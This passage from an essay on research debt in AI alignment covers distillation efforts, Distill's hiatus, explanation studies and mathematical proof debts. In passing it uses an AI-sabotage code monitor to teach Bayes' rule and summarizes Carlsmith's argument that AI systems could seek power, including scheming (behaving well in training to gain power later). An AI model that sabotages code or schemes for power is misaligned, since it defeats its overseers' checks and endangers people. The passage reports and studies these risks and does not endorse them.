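and add that the vertical bar means "given". This is correct, but a newcomer can't tell from it what the formula is for.

An explainer starts by recovering the problem that made someone want the idea. Suppose a company uses a monitor to look for sabotage in AI-written code. Its engineers can plant sabotaged code and count how often the monitor flags it, but in daily use they need to know how likely flagged code is to be sabotaged. Bayes' rule turns the probability they can measure into the one they need. Authors tend to leave the problem out because they have known it for so long.

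The core intuition comes next. When sabotage is rare, a small error rate on the many honest submissions can produce more flags than a high detection rate on the few sabotaged ones. Say the monitor flags 90% of sabotaged submissions and 2% of honest ones, and one submission in 1,000 is sabotaged. Out of 100,000 submissions, 100 are sabotaged, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are correct, so a flagged submission has a 4.3% chance of being sabotaged, not 90%.

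A reader can't tell from a single example which of its features matter, so the explainer adds more. If sabotage were ten times as common, 31% of the flags would be correct. If the monitor flagged 90% of honest code too, the chance that flagged code was sabotaged would stay at one in 1,000. If it never flagged honest code, every flag would be correct, however rare sabotage was. From these cases a reader can work out that the share of correct flags depends on how common sabotage is and on how much more often the monitor flags sabotaged code than honest code.

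That suggests odds are a better notation, because they reduce the whole rule to one multiplication. The monitor flags sabotaged code 45 times as often as honest code (90% versus 2%). The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, so after a flag they are 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. If a second monitor with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes also flags the code, the reader multiplies by 45 again and gets about 2 to 1. In the textbook notation, she would have to work out a new denominator.

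In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested a change of this kind by giving students problems like this one, stated either in percentages or as counts of cases. Both versions contained the same facts, and the students were not taught anything beforehand. They reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. A 2017 meta-analysis of many such experiments found much lower averages, about 4% and 24%, so most people got the answer wrong even with counts. Unlike the editing experiment with economics papers, these studies changed the form of the idea itself, so they are evidence for digestion, though only for a very small idea.

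Finally, the explainer watches somebody use the explanation. One suggestion in the discussion of Wentworth's call for distillers was to sit next to a member of the intended audience while she reads and ask her to think aloud, as software designers do with a new program. The best questions to ask are ones the text doesn't cover. For example, the explainer could ask what the odds are if the engineers run the same monitor twice on the same code and it flags the code both times. A reader who has only memorized the multiplication will say 2 to 1, but one who understands the rule will see that if the monitor always gives the same result on the same code, the second flag adds no information and the odds are still 1 to 22. If several readers get this wrong, the explanation needs another example.

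The steps rarely happen in this order, and a later one can expose a mistake in an earlier one. The editors of Distill (2018) describe the best explanations as interfaces to ideas, meaning ways of thinking with a concept, rather than a layer of polish. Their example is an article by Gabriel Goh on momentum, a method for training models faster by carrying part of each update into the next. While building an interactive diagram of how he and other specialists picture the method, Goh found gaps in his own thinking.

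### Distill's four years

Distill was an attempt to get more of this work done. According to Distill (2021), the journal's founders meant it to be an adapter between traditional and online publishing. Universities reward scientific publications, but many people didn't regard explanations, visualizations and interactive articles as real ones. If a journal published them, their authors could earn the usual academic credit, and more researchers would produce them.

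By August 2018, a little over a year after its formal launch, Distill had published 12 papers and drawn more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, because it is easier to publish only strong work when publishing few papers. Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers can run and change the code behind a diagram. Over 6,000 readers opened one, about 3% of those who saw these articles.

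Volunteers with research jobs edited the articles. They knew that most researchers lacked the necessary design skills, so they helped authors with diagrams, style and structure, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. With about 83,000 readers per paper, even 80 hours of editing would save more time than it took if each reader saved four seconds. But by 2018 the editors were severely over capacity. Some authors had to wait through a slow and indecisive review.

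Distill's prize for explanatory work ran into the same shortage of time. It drew 59 submissions, several of them lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to judge those. In August 2018 they had not yet awarded that year's prize. They blamed this partly on their own perfectionism and hoped to choose a winner by Thanksgiving.

The editors then tried to shift from mentoring individual authors to help that took less time per article, but it wasn't enough. On 2 July 2021 they announced a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely. Several volunteers had burned out by then. The editors also gave up the theory behind the journal. They now thought that liberal institutions would take a high-quality article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones remained unmoved even when it appeared in a journal. They had also come to see the primary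 bottleneck as the effort these articles take and the unusual combination of scientific and design expertise they require, rather than the lack of a venue.

Being a journal had made some of the work harder. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to accept the article. Often the help came too late, because the author had already settled the foundations. Editors sometimes contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, but a co-author can't be an independent judge. Few people were both able and willing to write such articles, so many of the authors were editors, which some critics saw as a kind of corruption. The editors held back several of their own articles for this reason, even though they thought readers would have valued them.

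Their diagnosis is credible partly because it counts against their own project, but it doesn't rule out weak incentives as a cause. People with the right mix of skills are rare partly because few employers want that mix, and the effort required is a bigger obstacle when nobody pays for it. Distill tested whether the status of a journal article would change what universities reward, but not what would happen if universities hired and promoted people for explaining research. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Hamidah Oderinwale (2025) similarly argues that academics are too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, and that measures such as the h-index, which counts a researcher's well-cited papers, never suited interactive articles.

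Part of the bottleneck also came from Distill's format. Oderinwale points out that an interactive article needs a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The monitor example above, by contrast, needed only arithmetic. She proposes that researchers share diagrams and other components for later authors to embed, and that communities edit explanations together, as on Wikipedia. Shared components would reduce the design work, but they wouldn't help anyone find the core intuition. Collaborative editing depends on people contributing, and she reports that most papers on alphaXiv, a site that lets readers comment on new papers, have no comments.

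In 2021 the editors expected most articles of this kind to appear on their authors' own websites. Olah has since done this at Anthropic, where he and his colleagues have used their own site to publish long illustrated articles on how language models work. They write these articles as part of their jobs, so the work doesn't rely on volunteers editing in their spare time.

### Alignment calls for distillers

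In April 2022, Wentworth proposed making explanation somebody's job in *Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022). He judged many technical alignment researchers "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their results, and said that even good writers lose time on it. He published one of his own posts, on abstractions, about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so much work. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

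Wentworth described two roles for distillers. An independent distiller picks published work and explains its purpose, its central intuition and how that intuition fits the intended application, using new examples. His model for this role was Rob Miles, who makes alignment videos, though for a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking. Mark Xu had done this for Christiano and for another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger. Kosoy and her colleagues were looking for someone like this to help with infra-Bayesianism.

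The adjunct role addresses the problem Nguyen encountered with amplification, where the public version of an idea lagged behind its inventor's. Someone who talks to the inventor every week can publish the current version, and may speed up the research by finding a good example. But an adjunct needs a researcher willing to be interrupted, and Wentworth expected finding one to be the hard part. A mathematician who replied to Wentworth doubted that researchers should be expected to explain less of their own work. In one of his two fields, authors had to explain themselves thoroughly, while in the other, poor and incomplete explanations were standard, though he granted that the second sometimes moved faster.

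Jonas Hallgren made a broader case for distillation. He pictured alignment as a front on which separate groups advance, each with its own way of looking at the problem. A stuck group can look for a similar problem that another group has solved, but only if it can find and understand that group's work. Simpler explanations make this faster, and clearer terms make it easier to see what an approach is good for. Most ambitiously, someone who re-examines one group's problem with another group's methods may find new questions, even without answering them. Hallgren's example, which he called fictional, was infra-Bayesian researchers borrowing from work on getting an AI system to report what it knows.

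Hallgren offered only a model. He gave no cases in which a distillation had led one alignment group to another's solution, and he had very little confidence in his sketch of how much faster research would become. He had left the essay unpublished for six months because he was never satisfied with it.

#### Contests and courses

A student group at the University of California, Berkeley, acted on Wentworth's call within weeks. In late April 2022 it announced a distillation contest for students, with prizes of up to $2,500. By the deadline in May, 165 people had registered interest, and the organizers had received 48 separate submissions from 26 universities. Five judges who worked on alignment scored the entries for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, with extra points for anything exceptional that the other criteria missed. The winner, Adam Khoja, explained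 a research program of Wentworth's. The organizers awarded 17 cash prizes, so about a third of the entries won money.

The main organizer estimated that she and others had spent 130 to 150 hours on the contest, roughly three hours per entry. She judged its success mostly by the people it found. Most of the entrants from Berkeley had never dealt with her group before, and the winner seemed to be at about the right level for a well-known research training program. She and a few others also learned from the entries, but the contest didn't measure what readers understood. It may have been worth the time as a way to find talented students, but helping readers understand alignment research was at best a secondary benefit.

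That summer, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization in San Francisco, offered rewards for material the public could follow. According to *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, it accepted work published after 4 August 2022 and expected most winning entries to take less than half an hour to read, watch or listen to. The entries may have informed outsiders, but explaining the risks of AI to the public does little to help researchers build on each other's results.

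Hallgren and Callum McDougall tried training instead. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (Hallgren, 2022) described a six-week course, starting in September, for groups of three or four participants and a facilitator. Participants would spend two weeks forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and studying how successful researchers write, then one week understanding difficult material and two weeks writing their own distillation. In the last week, they would review whether their hypothesis had held up. The organizers admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant thought the beginning was too theoretical and suggested that participants write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. That is probably right, since a hypothesis about good explanations isn't worth much until someone has seen where readers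 get confused.

#### Why many of the results disappointed

In May 2022, *How to get people to produce more great exposition* predicted that the push for more exposition would mostly yield mediocre explanations. The post argued that explainers mainly lack skill, rather than the motivation or time that encouragement and money could provide. In its view, basically nobody knows how to produce good explanations reliably, and the skill is hard to learn alone. Mentors could pass it on, but only to a few people. The post therefore proposed that researchers study exposition as a science and look for techniques that anyone could learn, much as courses now teach students to write proofs.

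Wentworth agreed with the criticism. He replied that his call had taken little effort to write, but that he didn't think it addressed the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about funding, because he expected great explainers to be unusually easy to identify, since their work is public and even people with less expertise can tell whether they understand it. The main danger is that readers only think they have understood, but they can largely check this by using what they learned. Another researcher in the discussion wrote that most of the alignment distillations he had seen, including many of his own, had been good exercises for their authors and useless for most other people.

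A later reviewer of Wentworth's post on LessWrong reached much the same verdict. Some distillations from the wave had been great, but many felt "kinda meh", and the reviewer had begun to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. People often write distillations while still learning a subject, which is reasonable for each of them, but most aren't skilled yet, so good distillations become harder to find. The reviewer didn't blame Wentworth, who had asked for distillers with particular skills, whereas contests and training programs had mostly produced distillations.

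These are the impressions of a few people, none of whom counted the good and bad posts. But they agree with each other, and they wanted the effort to work. The wave of 2022 also suggests how a campaign against research debt can add to it. A beginner's summary of a difficult post gives the next newcomer one more thing to read, and she can't judge whether to trust the summary or the original.

The people who became good at explaining also had reasons to stop. Xu apparently meant to go on to technical research, a path Wentworth expected to be common. The applicant who criticized the course called distillation a Plan B in case research engineering didn't work out. If distilling is mainly a way into research, the field keeps losing its best distillers and replacing them with beginners. A commenter on Wentworth's post feared that distilling could also hurt anyone who wanted an academic career.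 He had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of aging in livelier language, with full credit to its author, and when he described the project on a forum for academics, several people called it plagiarism. He had first said he would "publish" it, which they took to mean in a journal, but he found that explaining the misunderstanding hardly helped.

Interviews avoid some of these problems. The researcher already understands the work, so the interviewer only needs to know enough to ask about what is missing. One commenter recommended Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in which alignment researchers discuss their work at length, saying it was accessible but detailed enough to form opinions from. A transcript can make a researcher's private version of an idea public in an afternoon, though it isn't a finished explanation.

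### When a clear explanation misleads

Readers need to check their understanding by using it, as Wentworth suggests, because their own impressions are a poor guide. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos that explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the speaker stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly from the same script. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more of it, but the two groups remembered about the same amount when tested.

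In a larger experiment in Harvard physics courses, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students either to polished lectures by experienced instructors or to classes in which they worked on the same problems in small groups before hearing the solution. Both groups had the same handouts. The students in the active classes did better on a test afterwards but felt that they had learned less. They took their struggle with a problem as a sign that they didn't understand it, whereas a smooth lecture gave students a feeling of understanding.

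The experiments undermine praise as a measure of an explanation's success. Judges who rate clarity in a contest, or readers who leave enthusiastic comments on a post, may be responding to fluency. Neither experiment supports explaining things badly, though. Carpenter and colleagues changed only the delivery, and the fluent speaker's students did no worse. Deslauriers and colleagues compared listening to lectures with working through problems, and their active classes also needed well-chosen problems and clear solutions. Both experiments used short lessons and students, and a researcher who has to build on a result will discover sooner than a student whether she has understood it.

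In 2009, the programmer Brent Yorgey described a related trap for explainers, which he called the "monad tutorial fallacy". Monads are an abstract way of combining steps of a computation in the programming language Haskell, and they are known for being hard for beginners. Yorgey imagined a programmer who works through the details of monads for a week and suddenly realizes that they are like burritos. The programmer then writes a tutorial that tells everyone to think of monads as burritos, and it helps nobody. The comparison had seemed so illuminating to him because he had already spent a week struggling with the details.

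Yorgey's story is a serious objection to distillation as alignment researchers often describe it. If understanding comes from the struggle, an explainer can't convey the core intuition in a sentence. But Yorgey concluded that people learn by moving from concrete cases to abstract ones, and that teachers should help them do it. Two months later he published a long guide to Haskell's abstractions, including monads. In the monitor example, someone who read only that a small error rate on a large pile produces many flags might not be able to calculate anything. By working through the cases that follow that sentence, she can repeat the useful part of the explainer's struggle in a few minutes, without the wrong turns. It is much less certain that this works as well for a large theory as for a small formula.

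A clear explanation can also make people too confident in a wrong idea. In a 2017 experiment, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had people without medical training read articles about medical research, some written for the public and others for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgment of them. The simpler writing seems to have made them underestimate how much they still depended on experts. If the same happens in alignment, a polished account of an unproven theory would attract people to it faster than the theory deserves. Natural abstractions seems to have attracted some junior researchers this way.

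Waiting for an idea to mature before explaining it has drawbacks. In 2018 Distill's editors worried that their high standards encouraged authors to keep results to themselves until they were very mature. The reviewers of Wentworth's theory found its gaps by explaining it, so explaining an idea may be how a field learns that it is wrong. A better rule is to match the polish of an explanation to how much people already rely on the idea. A rough note with clearly marked guesses is enough for a new proposal. A claim that dozens of people repeat, such as those about coherence theorems, deserves a careful explanation even if it may be false, because an error does the most damage when many people rely on it.

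### Explanatory work in 2025 and 2026

Arbital was a website that Yudkowsky and a small team built in the mid-2010s to explain mathematics and alignment. Its guide to Bayes' rule taught the rule in terms of odds and offered readers different routes depending on how much mathematics they said they knew. The team stopped developing the site in 2017, and it gradually became slow and unreliable. In February 2025 the LessWrong team and Yudkowsky's institute moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. They also rebuilt some of its features, including "lenses", alternative versions of a page for readers with different backgrounds.

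The move saved some of the most careful explanations in the field from disappearing. Most of the alignment pages were written before anyone had a capable language model to study, though, and the move didn't update them. Letting anyone edit a page also doesn't ensure that someone will. The Alignment Forum's page on coherence arguments, for example, is a stub.

Newcomers can also turn to textbooks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024, and the French Center for AI Safety maintains the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook. Both save beginners from assembling a reading list out of forum posts. However, Oderinwale saw no successor to Distill in April 2025, and textbooks can't replace it because they cover settled or widely discussed ideas, not last month's results.

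Review articles could fill that gap, but they have become harder to share. On 31 October 2025, arXiv, the site where most computer scientists post their papers, announced that its computer-science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made such papers quick to write, and the section was receiving hundreds of reviews a month. Its moderators thought most were little more than annotated bibliographies. They described the change as stricter enforcement, since reviews had never been an official category and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

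The rule should reduce the number of low-quality surveys, such as those that list papers with a sentence on each and distill little. But it also delays good surveys by months, which matters in a field whose results date quickly. Researchers can post their own new results at once without review but have to wait for peer review before posting an explanation of other people's results, which is the opposite of the incentive Distill's founders wanted. Alignment researchers are less affected than most because they can still publish surveys on LessWrong or their own websites, though fewer people outside the field will see them there.

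In 2022, a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Call For Distillers* asked when language models could start to do distillation. The flood of reviews suggests an answer. Models can now produce text that looks like a distillation in seconds, but the evidence on whether it helps readers is mixed so far.

In 2024 David Markowitz reported experiments in which GPT-4 wrote summaries of scientific papers for the public. These were simpler than the scientists' own summaries, and people who read them could describe the research better afterwards. But Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, and found that many models overgeneralized the conclusions. For example, a finding about the patients in one study would become a general claim about a treatment. The models' summaries were almost five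 times as likely as human experts' summaries to contain such broad claims, and asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. The models in both studies have since been replaced, so the error rates may be out of date, but a reader who hasn't read the original still can't tell when a summary overstates the findings.

The most encouraging result comes from another physics course at Harvard. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the earlier comparison of lectures with active classes, built an AI tutor and tested it against active classes. Students who used the tutor at home learned more in less time. However, the researchers had written the tutor's instructions around established teaching methods and given it worked solutions so that it wouldn't have to find its own. People had worked out how to explain this physics long ago, and the tutor adapted the delivery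 to each student. Such a tutor could be a large part of the remedy for the plainest kind of research debt, where a good explanation exists but doesn't reach the reader in a form she can use.

None of these experiments involved researchers trying to build on a new result. OpenAI's release of October 2026 would be good material for such an experiment. Experimenters could randomly give mathematicians either an original paper from the release or a model's rewrite of it, then ask them to prove a related statement that neither version contains. They would also have to ask the mathematicians how well they thought they had understood the paper, to see whether the rewrite made them better at proving the statement or only more confident.

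## Whether alignment carries more research debt than mature fields

People who say that alignment has a lot of research debt may mean that the field's total is large, that its typical result is badly explained, or that researchers add debt faster than they reduce it. A field can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The table compares two invented fields, measuring each field's debt as the hours a reader would lose to missing explanations if she needed every result the field still uses.

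| | Mature field | Young field |
|---|---|---|
| Results in use | 10,000 | 500 |
| Hours lost per result | 2 | 10 |
| Total debt in hours | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours added each year | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Hours paid off each year | 1,800 | 300 |

The young field has a quarter of the mature field's total research debt, but five times as much per result. Its debt grows by 1,500 hours (30%) a year, compared with 200 hours (1%) for the mature field. If both fields kept adding the same number of hours each year, the young field would have more total debt within twelve years. A student choosing a subject should care mostly about the hours lost per result, while a funder deciding whether to pay for explanations should care more about the growth.

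### Starting again from the foundations

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to expect young fields to carry a heavy research debt per result. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how writers before Newton disagreed about what light was. Some thought it consisted of particles that came off objects, some that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and some that the eye sent something out. With no common beliefs to take for granted, each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and he spent much of his book arguing with the other schools. Newton gave the field its first paradigm, Kuhn's word for an achievement that gives a community shared concepts, methods and problems. After that, a textbook could cover the foundations, and researchers could start where it ended.

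Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", and parts of it fit the description. Someone who writes about corrigibility, for example, has to explain which of several definitions she means. The field now has textbooks, but they mostly survey rival approaches, so an author can't cite a chapter and assume readers accept it.

Kuhn also noticed that a paradigm makes research harder for outsiders to read. Benjamin Franklin wrote his book on electricity for anyone interested, but later physicists wrote short articles for colleagues who had read the same textbooks. A paradigm therefore lowers the debt per result for people inside the field and can raise it for everyone else. Chi Nguyen, who had no background in machine learning, reconstructed much of Christiano's agenda in four weeks, although with mistakes. Hardly anyone without a background in algebraic geometry could do the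 same with a recent paper in that field.

### The arguments for AI risk

Even alignment's most basic argument, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, went for years without an account that its critics and defenders could share. In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the classic versions in an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. According to the institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought work on AI was among the best ways to do good. But people had committed millions of dollars and many careers because of these arguments, and he wanted the arguments "much more sussed out". One of his objections was that they described a sudden jump from weak systems to one that could overpower everybody. If abilities grow gradually, developers may see misbehavior in weaker systems and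 correct it in time.

*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* is a detailed response with 80 minutes of video, so comparing the two sides meant going through about four hours of recordings. The respondent himself said that articles are better than interviews for analyzing a text closely. A commenter said that Garfinkel had been writing up more of his case, but didn't know whether he still planned to finish.

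Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did much of the missing work in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which he circulated in 2021. He broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true:

- Developers will be able to build AI systems that plan and have advanced abilities (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
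- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- They will end up permanently disempowering humanity (40%).
- That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Dividing the argument into separate claims lets critics say which ones they disagree with. Garfinkel's objection about gradual progress, for instance, applies mainly to the fourth and fifth claims, because developers who see problems early have more chances to correct them. Carlsmith's second report, published in 2023, is about whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, a behavior alignment researchers call scheming.

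Garfinkel's complaint was therefore fair in 2020, but it describes the field less well today. Unusually, the work that answered it came from a grantmaker, which paid a philosopher to write out the argument and then paid for reviews of it. In a mature field, researchers might expect journals to provide that service.

### Knowledge that stays private

Researchers can't explain a result to outsiders if their employer won't let them publish it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, when they started selling products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said that most of their comments concerned appearances. This affected which projects people started, since they didn't want to spend months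 on a paper that might never be published. Another former researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

Some researchers outside the companies choose to publish little. In 2023 David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons he had heard for avoiding machine-learning conferences. The first, as quoted in Transformer, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The others were that people didn't know how to write conference papers and that they were too busy. Some theorists also hold work back because they fear it would help developers make AI more capable.

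Krueger's first reason has the same weakness as the small-audience defense of infra-Bayesianism, since the audience may be small because outsiders can't read the work. Unpublished results also differ from other research debt because distillers can't work on texts they haven't seen. Drug companies and chip makers keep secrets too, so private knowledge doesn't clearly put alignment behind other applied fields. But secrecy matters more in alignment because outsiders have to judge whether a company's system is safe, and the company knows the most about it.

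### Old methods under new names

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, accused alignment researchers of creating research debt by ignoring other people's work. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, he wrote that the AI safety interpretability community was small and closely connected, and that its senior members often advised newcomers to start projects without reading much. As a result, he said, the community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. Of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability research he had co-written, only one covered the community's favorite approach, tracing small circuits inside a network, and the community's work made up a significant part of only four.

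Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had discussed the "entanglement" of a network's representations in 2012, and a large literature on it followed. In 2016 another group, studying how programs represent words with several meanings, used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". Chris Olah and his colleagues wrote about neurons of this kind in 2017 and 2020 and called them polysemantic. Casper thought they engaged too little with the work on entanglement, though he found a later paper from Olah's group much more thorough. He complained that two groups were now studying the same problem under different names, and a student who searched for one name could miss the other group's papers.

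Olah had helped name research debt in March 2017, so the example shows that even someone who cares a great deal about explanation can add to the noise. An author who writes well for one community may leave readers in another unable to tell how her work relates to theirs.

Casper's readers disagreed about how much of this was harmful. One commenter saw the same thing in research on how machines learn human values, and added that the community's way of testing explanations of a network seemed closely related to existing academic work on causal abstraction. Another thought the forum's knowledge of causality did not go beyond a 2008 textbook. One reader strongly downvoted the post because he considered reframing and reinventing valuable, and someone else thought "renaming" was far too strong a word for some of the cases. Casper replied that productive reframing certainly exists, but that this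 was no reason to welcome redundant work done in isolation. *Why mechanistic?* (2025), a blog post, likewise describes academics starting research on language models that then continued under a new label.

The criticism is more accurate about the missing references than about the ideas. An entangled representation mixes several factors. Superposition, as Olah's group came to use the word, is the hypothesis that this happens because a network has more features to store than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns. The two ideas are different, but a reader needs to know how they are related.

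Mature fields also rediscover things. In 1994 a medical researcher, Mary Tai, published a method for finding the area under a curve by cutting it into strips, and named it after herself. It was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus, and hundreds of later papers cited hers. To show that alignment rediscovers things more often, Casper would have needed the rate of rediscovery in another field.

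### What mathematics owes

Mathematics has textbooks, shared standards and centuries of practice, yet it still carries some enormous research debts. The largest may be the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, the set of symmetries of some object. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations (including the one that leaves it unchanged) and four reflections. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple groups, somewhat as they factor whole numbers into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group, and each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

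The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. They wrote almost all of it between 1950 and the early 1980s, and for the first two decades they had no overall strategy. Reading 12,500 pages at two pages an hour would take about three years of full-time work. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. He was wrong about one class of groups, and mathematicians relied on the theorem despite this large gap until two colleagues filled it in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

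Gorenstein died in 1992. He had the best view of the whole proof, according to an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, and nobody after him understood all of it. Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* describes aging specialists trying to save the proof before they died too. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reports that a small group was then partway through a new version. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the tenth in 2023, with more still to come. The group can simplify the proof because its members know how it ends. The original mathematicians didn't know how many exceptions they would find, so they often used methods more general than necessary and identified the same families several times.

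This digestion has taken highly qualified people three decades so far. But the number of pages exaggerates the debt, because the theorem is clearly stated and only the few people who need its proof have to work through it. A mathematician can often prove something about all finite groups by reducing the question to simple groups and checking each type on the list, without reading any of the proof. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that work on the McKay conjecture, which relates every finite group to a smaller group inside it, stalled until mathematicians had the classification to build on. Mathematicians accept the theorem partly because they trust the specialists, and *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) studies the roles that trust and consensus played in its history.

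Alignment has few results that people can use in this way. Someone who wanted to apply Christiano's amplification or Wentworth's natural abstractions couldn't just quote a conclusion, because she would need to know what the author meant and which parts he had established. A vague 20-page argument may therefore take more of its readers' time than a 12,500-page proof.

#### The foundations of symplectic geometry

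The other large debt comes from symplectic geometry, a field that developed out of equations for the motion of bodies such as planets. It grew quickly after the mid-1980s, when people arrived from several branches of mathematics without a common background. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) compares it to a gold-rush town.

One of the first big goals of symplectic geometry was to prove the Arnold conjecture, which predicts a minimum number of points that certain transformations must leave in place. A proof would have to count these points by counting where complicated spaces intersect. A simple version is counting where a curve crosses a horizontal line. If the curve runs along the line for a stretch, they meet at infinitely many points, so mathematicians nudge the curve until it crosses cleanly. In symplectic geometry they couldn't nudge everything at once,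 so they had to make small adjustments in many regions and then fit these together consistently, which was much harder than people had expected.

In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono claimed a complete proof in a paper of just over 100 pages, using a new tool called Kuranishi structures. Few people could follow it. For example, one step depended on a brief reference to a 1986 paper that many readers didn't know. Some tried to read the proof and failed, and others heard about their trouble and never tried. Fukaya told Quanta Magazine that he had given talks and written expository papers for years, but none of it had worked. Most specialists kept to special cases that didn't need Kuranishi structures. The symplectic geometer Mohammed Abouzaid pointed out that this was sensible for each of them but bad for the subject.

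After 16 years, Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim sent Fukaya a list of objections. He was pleased to get what he considered the first serious mathematical reaction to the work. He and his collaborators answered at length in an online group and then posted more than 400 pages of papers. The two sides still disagreed about whether the original contained errors or just gave a normal amount of detail, but mathematicians agreed that the approach worked once someone had filled in the details. By 2017 the field also had two alternative methods. Abouzaid described one of them, by John Pardon, as succinct and clear, and wished that Pardon had produced it ten years earlier.

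Symplectic geometry was young when this debt arose, so although people sometimes cite the dispute as evidence that mature fields have heavy debts too, it supports the opposite view about as well. Helmut Hofer, who has worked on the field's foundations since the 1990s, thinks that in a mature field people can write short proofs that others easily understand, and he didn't think symplectic geometry had reached that point. A paper with all the details might still run to several hundred pages. Fukaya's readers lacked the common training that Kuhn associated with mature fields, so he couldn't tell which steps they would find obvious, and his attempts at explanation failed for much the same reason as the paper.

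A mature field can also leave a result in this state for longer. In the 1960s Gregory Freiman proved that if adding a set's members to each other produces few different sums, the set must lie inside a very regular pattern. Timothy Gowers said in Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023) that the proof was so hard to understand that nobody was absolutely sure it was correct. It had less influence than it deserved until Imre Ruzsa found an elegant new argument in the 1990s. By comparison, about fifteen years passed between the first strong claims about coherence theorems in AI safety and Thornley's correction.

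Mathematics must have far more research debt in total than alignment, which had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025 by one count. The two fields are closer in debt per result. The mathematical cases are famous because they are extreme, and most theorems that students need are in textbooks. In alignment, the poorly explained ideas included some of the best known, such as amplification and natural abstractions. This suggests that the conceptual parts of alignment have more debt per result on average, although nobody has taken a representative sample of either field.

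### Why large fields can keep adding debt

In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. He argued that people respond by training for longer, specializing more narrowly and working in teams. He tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The average age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, teams grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields.

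Some of this burden would remain even if every explanation were perfect, because there is more to know. Research debt is the avoidable part, and Jones's figures can't separate it from the rest. They suggest that a newcomer to alignment has an advantage, since she can read most of what matters on a narrow question in months. But this doesn't prove that alignment has been explained well, because physics may take longer to learn due to the amount of material.

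Researchers in large fields also have trouble noticing new work. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analyzed about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, covering 241 subjects. They compared years in which a subject had few papers with years in which it had many. When electrical and electronic engineering had about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At about 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from 44% to a little over 20%. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year.

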